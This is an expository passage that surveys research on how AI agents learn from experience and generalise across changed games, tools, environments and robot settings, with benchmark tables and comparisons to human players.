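Sonnet 5 improved faster than any other model when the instance stayed the same, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the instance changed. Much of what it learned was apparently specific to the original instance. Opus 5 improved more slowly than Sonnet 5 when the instance stayed the same but kept most of its rate of improvement when the instance changed. Qwen 3.8 Max's rate did not drop.

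The smallest differences may be due to chance. The researchers give no margin of error for these slopes, but in their main results the slopes for re-shuffled games vary by one to two points between trials. Qwen's result also covers only nine games. Sonnet 5's drop of 2.67 points is probably too large to be chance.

A slope can also understate how well an agent learns, because an agent that learns everything at once has little left to gain. Suppose that one agent scores 20 in the first episode and 80 in the other nine, while another improves steadily from 20 to 80 over the same ten episodes. The first is the better learner, but its slope is about 3.3, compared with 6.7 for the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's low slope in Codex could therefore mean that it learned little or that it did well from the start.

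Epoch AI's earlier *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little sign that models improved over repeated plays of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. In Learn2Play Bench, by contrast, all eleven models that ran in OpenCode scored higher in later episodes than in earlier ones. The benefit of experience may be easier to see in these games because they are built around rules that a player can discover.

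### Bosses' desks and a king's dinner

A record of the game SynergyCorp shows an agent applying a learned rule to new cases. The player has 30 actions to win over a series of bosses. Objects on each boss's desk indicate which actions that boss will like, though some are decoys. By the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned to use these clues. It looked at each new boss's desk, often chose an effective action straight away, and scored 137, the highest possible score.

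Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 faced the same bosses, worked out each one's preferences by trial and error, and scored 67. Sonnet 5 had carried over the sensible procedure of testing every new boss, but not the rule that would have made the tests unnecessary.

In Poisoner, the player serves a king one dish at each of three banquets, choosing from a menu of eight. The king accepts only dishes that are spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. Sourness, saltiness and temperature make no difference. Every menu includes at least one dish that meets all five conditions and at least one that meets only four.

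Every accepted dish must meet all the conditions, so a property that differs between two accepted dishes can't be one of those conditions. Kimi K3 used this reasoning to draw conclusions that apply to any menu. It compared the dishes the king had accepted in the first two episodes and ruled out sourness. When the king then accepted a dish that wasn't hot, the model ruled out temperature and went on to test saltiness.

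In one trial, GPT-5 mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its first five episodes. The king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others, but the agent's notes still recorded a policy of always choosing the same position. From the choices that worked, the agent had remembered the dish's position on the menu, which had nothing to do with why the king liked the dish.

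Such cases illustrate the difference but are not a basis for ranking the models. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost almost half its slope across all the re-shuffled games, but in Poisoner it reached a perfect score in every trial within five episodes, while Opus 5's best scores in that game averaged 67.

### Comparing agents with the best human players

College students, 21 to 30 for each game, also played through the same interface, without AI tools or code. The best student's top score, averaged across games, was 84.3. Opus 5 in Claude Code reached 81.8, Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2.

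That comparison favours people, because it takes the best of more than 20 players in each game, who may be a different person each time, while the agents' figures are averages over three trials. The average participant's top score was 43.6, lower than that of every agent tested except GPT-5 mini in OpenCode. The best players averaged 53.5 over all their episodes, against 62.3 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. So the strongest agents learned these games much better than a typical student and slightly less well than the best student in each game.

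The researchers then asked whether good players explore more. They measured how similar a player's actions were in consecutive episodes:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of actions in the two episodes and $M$ is the number that match in order. If each episode has ten actions and six match, the similarity is 0.6. The average similarity was 0.54 for the top three players in each game and 0.66 for Opus 5. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents did so 22% of the time.

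Both figures come from the fixed games, so they don't directly measure transfer to new instances. The agents' averages also include runs with no memory of earlier episodes. The 33% figure is based on only 13 new bests after 39 drops, so it could easily be off by 15 points. Selection matters here too, because the researchers chose these players for their high best scores, which favors players who set new records.

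People didn't always explore more. In Model Auditor, where the player must work out how a hidden machine behaves, one of the two best human players made 40 tests in the first episode and none in the last. Agents did better in that game by writing programs to check their theories, while the best human players did better at discovering recipes and choosing combinations.

### What an agent keeps from an episode

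A harness can store experience in several ways. The simplest is to put the complete record of earlier episodes into the prompt. In Reflexion, the model writes short lessons after each episode about what worked, what failed and what to try next. ReasoningBank also extracts lessons, but as more general advice. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that picks out important information from the game. Agent Workflow Memory extracts sequences of steps from successful episodes only.

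Learn2Play Bench compares these methods on all 20 games. The table gives averages over Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini.

| What carries over to the next episode | Average score | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.0 | −0.10 |
| Complete records | 44.5 | 3.04 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 43.7 | 1.71 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 41.2 | 2.42 |
| General advice (ReasoningBank) | 39.3 | 1.82 |
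| Workflows from successes only | 34.6 | 0.02 |

Complete records worked best on average, even though the harness does no abstraction when it supplies them. The advantage depended on the model. Kimi K3 had its steepest slope and highest top score with complete records, but Opus 5 averaged 51.3 with rewritten instructions and 48.2 with complete records. With Opus 5, complete records also cost more, about $3.09 per episode compared with $0.79 for written lessons.

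Workflows were barely better than no memory. A player who has won few episodes has few successes to learn from, and failures are often informative. In Poisoner, for instance, a rejected dish shows that at least one of its properties is wrong.

OpenCode leaves more decisions to the model, such as when to look back at earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both scored higher on average in OpenCode than with any of the storage methods. But GPT-5 mini scored 22.3, lower than its 30.5 with no memory between episodes, so being free to consult earlier feedback apparently helps only a model that uses it well.

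The models again scored higher in their own companies' harnesses. Opus 5's average score rose from 53.8 in OpenCode to 62.3 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 41.1 in OpenCode to 54.8 in Codex. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the models perform better there because they trained with those harnesses. This fits OpenAI's explanation of its model's trouble with ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

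### A rule that rests on one failure

GemForge shows how a summary can preserve a mistake. In this game, the player combines raw materials into gems, and gems into more valuable ones. In one run with EvoTest, Opus 5 tried to combine jade with opal and got worthless slag. The instructions for the fifth episode included a rule never to combine any gems of the second or third tier. This ruled out combinations the agent had never tried, including one that works. The run scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, out of a possible 791.

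One failure is weak evidence for such a broad rule. If two of six possible pairs work, a player choosing at random will fail on the first attempt two times in three. But once the agent follows the rule, it stops making the attempts that could prove the rule wrong, so every later episode seems to confirm it.

An agent that keeps the full record can see that it tried only one pair, but it may not check. In OpenCode, where earlier episodes remained available, Opus 5 also concluded from a failed attempt that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. Rewriting the instructions doesn't always do harm, either. With EvoTest, Kimi K3's best GemForge scores averaged 82 on the 100-point scale, against 29 with complete records, though both figures varied widely between trials. The researchers think mistakes like the one with jade and opal explain why complete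 records did best with Kimi K3, but they acknowledge that this one run doesn't establish it.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly compressed their experience into written lessons. Performance often improved briefly and then declined, sometimes to below that of the same agents without memory. One cause was that the agents grouped episodes with different structures and drew a lesson from the mixture. Showing the agents their earlier attempts instead worked about as well as giving them the lessons.

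Deleting a bad rule may not undo the damage. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that the agent can infer the same rule again from the records it produced while following it. In GemForge, an agent that had stopped combining gems would have a long record of games with no successful combinations. The paper's remedy is to store only the raw records and their outcomes. The agent may still work out rules for the current task, but it discards them afterwards. This gave a higher success rate on new tasks at a lower average cost.

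In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), however, coding agents did better with general insights from earlier tasks than with complete records of those tasks. Agents given a record sometimes copied its exact commands into a project with different files or a different programming language, where they failed.

These results are compatible, because a new task in a coding project can differ from the old one in far more ways than one Poisoner menu differs from another. The Learn2Play Bench results hint at the same pattern. For Opus 5, changing the instances lowered the learning slope by 0.88 with complete records and by only 0.40 with general advice. Complete records still gave the steeper slope on the changed instances (2.88 against 2.09), but these differences are uncertain because there were only three trials.

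The kind of change also matters. *MemTransfer* (2026) compared six forms of memory for an agent moving through a simulated warehouse. The agent's success varied less across starting places when it used summaries than when it used other forms of memory. But when a remembered route was out of date, the agent did worse with summaries than with complete trajectories. A summary may omit accidental details that would mislead the agent in a new place, along with details that would help it revise an old route. The experiment covers only one warehouse and one way of controlling the agent.

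### Searching memory for the same procedure

An agent with records of thousands of past tasks can't read them all before every new one, so its harness has to search for the relevant ones. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested this search separately from the agent's other abilities. For example, a harness that has stored a record of cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet should find that record when the new task is to clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer.

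Most such searches use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (384 in Krishnan's tests), and similar texts get similar lists. The harness then returns the stored texts whose lists are closest to the new task's.

Krishnan used 78 recorded household tasks from ALFWorld and 36 new requests, half of which involved objects that didn't appear in the records. Each search returned five records, and GPT-5 judged which of them followed a relevant procedure. The score is higher when the relevant records are ranked earlier. If the relevant records are first and third, for example, the score is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or about 0.83.

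| What the search compares | Familiar objects | New objects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of actions, task details and a summary | 0.844 | 0.592 | 30% |
| Keywords, weighted by how rare they are | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42% |
| Embeddings of actions and task details | 0.794 | 0.565 | 29% |
| Shared words | 0.780 | 0.456 | 42% |
| Embeddings of actions only | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35% |
| Embeddings of a summary without object names | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11% |

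The summaries ranked last with familiar objects but first with new ones. GPT-5 wrote them by replacing particular objects with general descriptions, so a record might read "locate item, heat item, place in storage". A search that compares such summaries can't be affected by the difference between an apple and a salt shaker.

Krishnan attributes much of the embeddings' weakness to the way the model combines the words of a text. It computes a list of numbers $e(w_i)$ for each of the $n$ words and takes the average:

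$$\text{embed}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e(w_i)$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so if each word's numbers were fixed, "heat the apple, then take it" would get the same embedding as "take the apple, then heat it", although only one is a possible procedure. In practice, each word's numbers also depend on the words around it, so the embedding keeps some information about order.

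Losing the order of the steps explains why such a search confuses procedures made of the same steps. It explains the drop with new objects less well, because the order is also lost when the objects are familiar. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the average includes the object names, so a request to clean a salt shaker may match a record of putting a salt shaker on a shelf better than a record of cleaning an apple.

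The size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the requests with new objects had as few as two relevant records, while the familiar ones always had more. Krishnan also used a single small embedding model. GPT-5's judgements agreed only weakly with those of people, who accepted some partly useful records that GPT-5 rejected. In a second test, every request had at least eight relevant records, but the test didn't include the summaries.

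The failure resembles that of people who had memorised the fortress story but didn't think of it when they read about the tumour. For an agent, though, the fault lies in the search and not necessarily in the language model, which may never receive the right record. GPT-5 could evidently describe the common procedure when it wrote the summaries. A harness could therefore search the summaries and then give the agent the full record, so that the agent wouldn't have to rely on a summary for the details.

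### Skills that help with one task and harm another

Re-shuffled games test whether an agent can solve a new version of the same task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the harder case of a different task that shares only part of the old one's structure. Many developers hope to achieve transfer in the harder case with *skills*, written instructions or short programs that an agent stores and reuses.

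*SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents curated skills for 87 tasks, and the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefits of skills shrink under more realistic conditions.

Skills that agents write for themselves are less reliable. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on series of tasks involving everyday apps, office documents and data analysis. One version of the agent wrote a skill after each complete task. The other divided each task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each subtask. Both versions used the same instructions for writing skills and could store the skills as text or code.

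| When the agent writes a skill | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| After each subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

On average, skills from whole tasks made the agents slightly worse and skills from subtasks made them slightly better, but some models changed much more. On the everyday apps, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 68.1% to 58.0% with text skills from whole tasks and to 52.3% with code skills. With skills from subtasks, it rose from 68.3% to 72.4% with text and 77.5% with code. Feng and colleagues also gave the skills from subtasks to the agent that worked on whole tasks. It did better with them than with its own, which suggests that the skills themselves made the difference.

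Suppose a phone company's agent records everything it did to cancel one customer's subscription. Some of those steps won't help when another customer wants to change an address. A separate note on how to look up an account would help with both requests.

Feng and colleagues tried to measure this quality. They embed a skill and all $N$ task descriptions and compute the similarity $c_j$ between the skill and each task. *Specificity* is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks are to each other. *Abstractness* measures how evenly the similarity spreads over the tasks:

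$$\text{abstractness}=\frac{\exp H(\text{softmax}(c/\tau))}{N}$$

The softmax function turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1, and the entropy $H$ is higher when the shares are more even. With 100 tasks, a skill that is equally similar to all of them has an abstractness of 1, and a skill whose entire share goes to one task has an abstractness of 0.01. The skill's *utility* is its specificity times its abstractness. "Check your work" would be relevant to every task but not close to any of them, while the record of one cancellation would be close to very few.

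Neither quality alone predicted success well, but their product did better. For the agents that worked by subtask, success rose from 22.8% on the tasks with the least useful retrieved skills to 31.0% on those with the most useful. Part of this rise could be because tasks that resemble many others are easier. But when Feng and colleagues split the stored skills into halves and reran the same tasks with each, the agents did better with the half with higher utility.

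A skill may also become specialised without anyone noticing, because it keeps improving on the tasks that shaped it. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) had agents refine a skill for handling PDF files in two jobs. Project managers mostly need summaries for executives, and data scientists need to extract data. Refinement raised scores by 11.7 points on the project manager's tasks and 6.2 points on the data scientist's. When the researchers swapped the two versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

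More varied experience can help. With one memory system, Hermes, skills from a narrow set of experience lowered scores on new tasks by 1.4 points, while skills from a diverse set raised them by 18.0. Three of the other four systems gained much less from the diverse set, and the fourth lost points with both sets.

The worst mistakes occur when a stored procedure fits the wording of a task but not its goal. *STRATA* (2026) describes such a case in ScienceWorld, where an agent had to find a living thing. Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it step by step. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the task. Linking each procedure to a warning about its opposite raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. The search found the right warning in all three tasks designed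 as traps, but the model still had to follow it.

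## Does training on varied environments close the gap?

The obvious remedy for an agent that fails when something changes is to vary more things during training. Researchers have tried this for years, first with agents that play simple video games and more recently with language models and robots. Their results also help explain why agents fail. If agents rely on shortcuts because their training was too uniform, enough variety should make them robust even to kinds of change that training never included. If they lack abstraction, variety should help with changes similar to those in training, but help less as the changes become less familiar.

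It isn't always obvious which changes are of a new kind. If the phone company's agent trains with fifty different names for the cancellation tool, a new rule about unpaid balances is a new kind of change, but a fifty-first name is still a familiar one. A test that uses only the fifty-first name can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that the agent will pass.

### Thousands of levels

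Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the right end of a level. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. The researchers trained neural networks on a fixed set of levels, gave each network the same amount of practice, and tested them on levels they had never played. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in training and in the test.

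| Training levels | Small network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 → 66.8 | 99.4 → 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 → 70.5 | 99.2 → 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 → 75.6 | 97.8 → 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 → 78.4 | 97.7 → 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 98.0 → 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 → 90.0 | 98.1 → 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. Training on more levels closed the gap, and the deeper network needed far fewer of them. After 4,000 levels, the deeper network did better on new levels than the small network did after training on an unlimited supply, so the benefit of variety also depends on what a network tends to learn from it. Closing the gap in mazes took even more training examples. An agent that could see only the cells around it solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap disappeared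 only at about 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found a pattern similar to CoinRun's in Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games they introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

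In all these tests, the same program generated the training levels and the new ones. The results therefore show that an agent can learn a procedure for a whole family of levels if it sees thousands of them, but not what it will do outside that family.

### The coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels that varied but always had the coin at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent avoided obstacles as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. In training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward.

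The agent still picks up many coins by accident, because they often lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the levels where the coin had been moved, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To check what the agent was heading for, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

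Placing the coin at random in a surprisingly small share of the training levels, just 2%, greatly reduced the problem. With 2% of levels altered, an agent that ignores the coin and runs right loses less than 1% of the available reward if it still collects more than half of the moved coins. The original 100,000 levels had no case in which the shortcut and the intended rule led to different places, just as the phone company's records had no customers with unpaid balances.

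The test still used the same kind of change as the altered 2%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) went a little further by placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent then found coins throughout the level, including places where no training coin had been. People who blame uniform training would expect this sort of gain, although the coin's position had already varied in training.

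Agents don't always extend a rule so well. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that always lay within a region in the top right corner of a maze. As they enlarged the region, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large. In a different maze, the target in training was a yellow line, so the agent had no way to learn whether the colour or the shape mattered. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

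Random variation can also fail because the informative levels are too rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares random variation with methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores a moved coin falls well short, so these methods train it on more levels like this, and they often prevented the problem where random variation did not. However, they depend on good estimates of the shortfall, and one of them did worse than random variation in a game about keys and chests. They also need a level generator that can move the coin, so someone must have anticipated that change.

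### Training in one environment and testing in another

The networks that played CoinRun were trained from scratch. A language model has already learned from an enormous variety of text, so it might need less variety in later training. Two studies from 2026 examined this by training language models in one environment and testing them in others with different observations, actions and goals.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, with reinforcement learning. Their environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model could initially do almost nothing in ScienceWorld, so before reinforcement learning they trained it to imitate trajectories from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows the model's success rates in per cent.

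| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each model got much better where it trained and worse everywhere else. Similarity between environments did little to prevent the declines. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld lowered performance in ScienceWorld more than training in Sokoban did.

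Liu and colleagues suggest that training does less damage to performance elsewhere when the training environment gives the agent more to read and requires longer plans. Sokoban's descriptions averaged 3,114 characters, compared with 1,572 for ALFWorld. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit equally well. Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld also partly disappeared when they trained the model in Sokoban for longer. Its success in ScienceWorld then fell to 9.7%, about the same as after ALFWorld training, though its WebShop score held up at 36.9%.

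They therefore tested the idea directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training episodes. They did this with both the warmed-up model and a version that had skipped the warm-up. Success in the other environments was higher with the added text in 11 of 15 comparisons, in one case 25.8% instead of 17.0%. But in 14 of the 15 it was still lower than before the reinforcement learning, so the added text mostly made the decline smaller.

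This is a more demanding test than new CoinRun levels, since a blue wall in a kitchen has nothing to do with shopping or pushing boxes. But it isn't perfectly clean, because one of the suggested distractions for ALFWorld is a monitor showing a page from WebShop, which would give the agent a look at a test environment.

More worryingly, the warm-up protected performance in the environments it covered but left Sokoban, which it had not included, more exposed to losses from later training. Without the warm-up, training in Sokoban cut success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%. With it, success fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But after training in WebShop, the warmed-up model fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in Sokoban, while the model without the warm-up stayed at about 12.5%. This is what we would expect if gains are limited to cases close to the trained ones.

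Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help models a great deal in new environments. When Liu and colleagues turned it off, the model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%, although it still did well in ALFWorld. The model trained in Sokoban improved more in Sokoban without reasoning than with it, but did worse in all three other environments. A model that goes directly from a familiar situation to an action may master its training environment without learning much that it can use elsewhere. However, Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off in the tests as well as in training, so part of the drop may come from having to answer without reasoning.

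### When training in one environment harms another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, got more encouraging results with five environments and two small Qwen models. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). These are the average scores of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

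| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 20 cases where the model was tested in an environment it hadn't trained in. The gains averaged only 3.4 points in these unfamiliar environments, compared with 41 points in the familiar one. It's hard to say why Liu and colleagues saw losses where Xi and colleagues mostly saw gains, because the models, the environments and the earlier training all differed.

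The biggest gain may have come from learning search skills that both environments reward. The untrained model tended to paste a shopper's whole request into WebShop's search bar. After practising with a search engine in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking out the relevant results. The model trained in ALFWorld had no such practice, and in one recorded SearchQA case it kept issuing almost the same search and getting the same answer.

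The biggest loss is harder to explain. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and they think the model came to depend on the list. But the smaller model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, while the larger model's rose slightly. Dependence on the lists doesn't easily explain why the two models got worse in different environments. A proper test would train the same model in BabyAI with and without the lists and change nothing else.

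Adding a second training environment helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training in WebShop alone raised the larger model's TextCraft score by 7 points, and following it with SearchQA, ALFWorld or BabyAI increased the gain to between 10 and 16. Training in TextCraft alone raised the ALFWorld score by 5 points, but adding WebShop, SearchQA or BabyAI left the model worse at ALFWorld than before any training. The order also mattered. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 16 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order.

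Xi and colleagues also trained a model in all five environments, and it did well in each. This shows that a model can learn several environments without forgetting the earlier ones, but it doesn't test transfer, because none of the environments was unfamiliar to the model.

People who blame uniform training could fairly object that one or two environments offer little variety, since CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to generalize. Transfer was much better within a single environment, where a model meets many different tasks. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5, though those tasks shared the same website and actions.

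### Changed interfaces and unreliable tools

Instead of adding whole environments, developers can vary one thing about an existing one. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains models with several versions of the same set of tools and adds a penalty for behaving differently from one version to another. Suppose that $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the original names and $q(a)$ is the probability of the equivalent action under new names. A standard measure of how much they differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

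$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If an agent cancels with probability 0.9 under one set of names and 0.6 under another, and otherwise checks the balance, the divergence is about 0.23. If the names make no difference, it is zero. This loss penalises an agent for being sensitive to the interface, whereas TPNLL, the extra loss described earlier, penalises it for losing its sensitivity to the task.

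The penalty improved accuracy on all three groups of interface changes that the researchers had kept out of training, without harming performance on the original interface. This is evidence that the training transfers beyond the particular changes a model has practised, though every change was to how tools are presented. When the researchers swapped the names of WebShop's actions, so that each name described the wrong action, the names still misled a trained agent that saw them directly. The experiments used models with up to 9 billion parameters and one training run per setting. They mostly tested single tool calls, so the effect on long tasks is unknown.

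In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning with unreliable simulated users and tools. The users were vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant details, and the tools returned errors or incomplete, misleading or redundant answers. Training began without this noise, and the researchers raised its amount and difficulty once the model's success rate with noise was within five points of its rate without it. The table gives average success rates over six kinds of customer-service task, such as retail and food delivery.

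| Model and training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

For both models, noisy training cut the gap between performance with and without noise by over a third compared with ordinary training, and it slightly improved performance without noise. But making every practice attempt noisy could hurt performance. On the delivery tasks with noise, the smaller model scored 16.0% after training without noise, 21.5% after the full method, in which at most half of the practice attempts were noisy, and 13.3% when all of them were noisy.

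The test used the same two kinds of noise as the training, unreliable users and unreliable tools, and some of the same researchers had designed it. Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that practice with common nuisances makes agents better at handling them. That is useful to a company that knows what tends to go wrong with its tools, but we can't use it to predict how the agent would respond to a new company policy. The gains from training on AGNI's altered terminals have the same limitation.

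### Robots and moved cameras

In robotics, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests several kinds of change at once, so its results show which ones still cause trouble. It is based on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up the black bowl next to the cookie box and placing it on a plate (*Libra-VLA*, 2026). *LIBERO-Plus* alters these tasks in seven ways: camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official rules allow training only on the standard tasks, so the models don't practise the changes beforehand. However, many of them were pretrained on a large scale and may have seen plenty of different kitchens and camera angles during that stage.

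One of the latest models, described in October in *ΔWAM* (2026), succeeded in 87.8% of the altered tasks. It scored above 90% when the arm started in a different position, the instruction was reworded or the background changed, but only 60.9% when the camera was moved and 58.4% when the objects were rearranged. Moving the camera is a superficial change, since the bowl has not moved and the same movement will pick it up. Rearranging the objects preserves the plan but requires different movements, as in the mirrored corridor.

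LIBERO-Plus had also trained an older model on more than 20,000 trajectories from its own generator of varied scenes. The model scored lower overall, at 79.6%, but reached 92.8% with moved cameras and 77.6% with rearranged objects. For these two changes, training on varied scenes improved performance more than a year of progress in robot models did.

How the variety enters training also matters. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares four ways of training a robot model:

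| Training | Standard camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standard camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Recordings from moved cameras mixed in | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Each moment shown from two cameras | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| The same pairs, with a penalty if the actions differ | About 93% | 87.2% |

Simply adding other camera angles to the training data made the robot worse at the standard tasks. Training on pairs of views avoided this, and the penalty added another 7.4 points with the same data. Much like the penalty for changed tool names, it explicitly trains the model to take the same action for two inputs, rather than leaving it to learn that they are equivalent. In both cases, someone had to know in advance which inputs were equivalent.

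A robot's design can also make it robust to a change it hasn't practised. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small model that handles what to do separately from where to do it. Its designers trained its 56 million parameters from scratch, without the large-scale robot pretraining its rivals had, and combined them with an existing vision-language model, which they left unchanged. It succeeded in 67.3% of tasks with rearranged objects, more than ΔWAM did. Rewording an instruction doesn't affect the part that moves the arm, because a separate planner first translates the instruction into a standard form. The design has no such protection against a moved camera, which cut the model's success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

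## How people abstract, and how they compare with machines on the same tasks

Varied training mostly helps an agent with the kinds of change its developers anticipated. People often cope with changes that nobody prepared them for, and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could explain how. Researchers have also compared people and machines on the same puzzles and games, though many of the machines that people beat easily are now several generations old.

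### Lining up relations

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand analogies by *structure mapping*, which means lining up the relations in one situation with those in another and matching objects that play the same role, even if the objects look nothing alike. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) gives the example of comparing an electric current to water flowing through a pipe. The wire and the pipe each carry a flow, so someone who knows that less water gets through a narrow pipe can guess that less current gets through a thin wire.

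Letter puzzles show the steps more exactly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, use this scrambled alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In one of their problems, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. Structure mapping would solve it like this:

1. Find the relations in the example. The letters q, a, h and v are neighbours in the scrambled alphabet. The first three stay the same, and the last moves two places along, from v past g to m.
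2. Line up the two strings. The letters k, w, b and f are also neighbours, so f corresponds to v because each comes last in its run.
3. Carry over the change. Two places after f, past z, comes t, so the answer is k w b t.

A solver who matched letters instead of relations might copy the m and answer k w b m.

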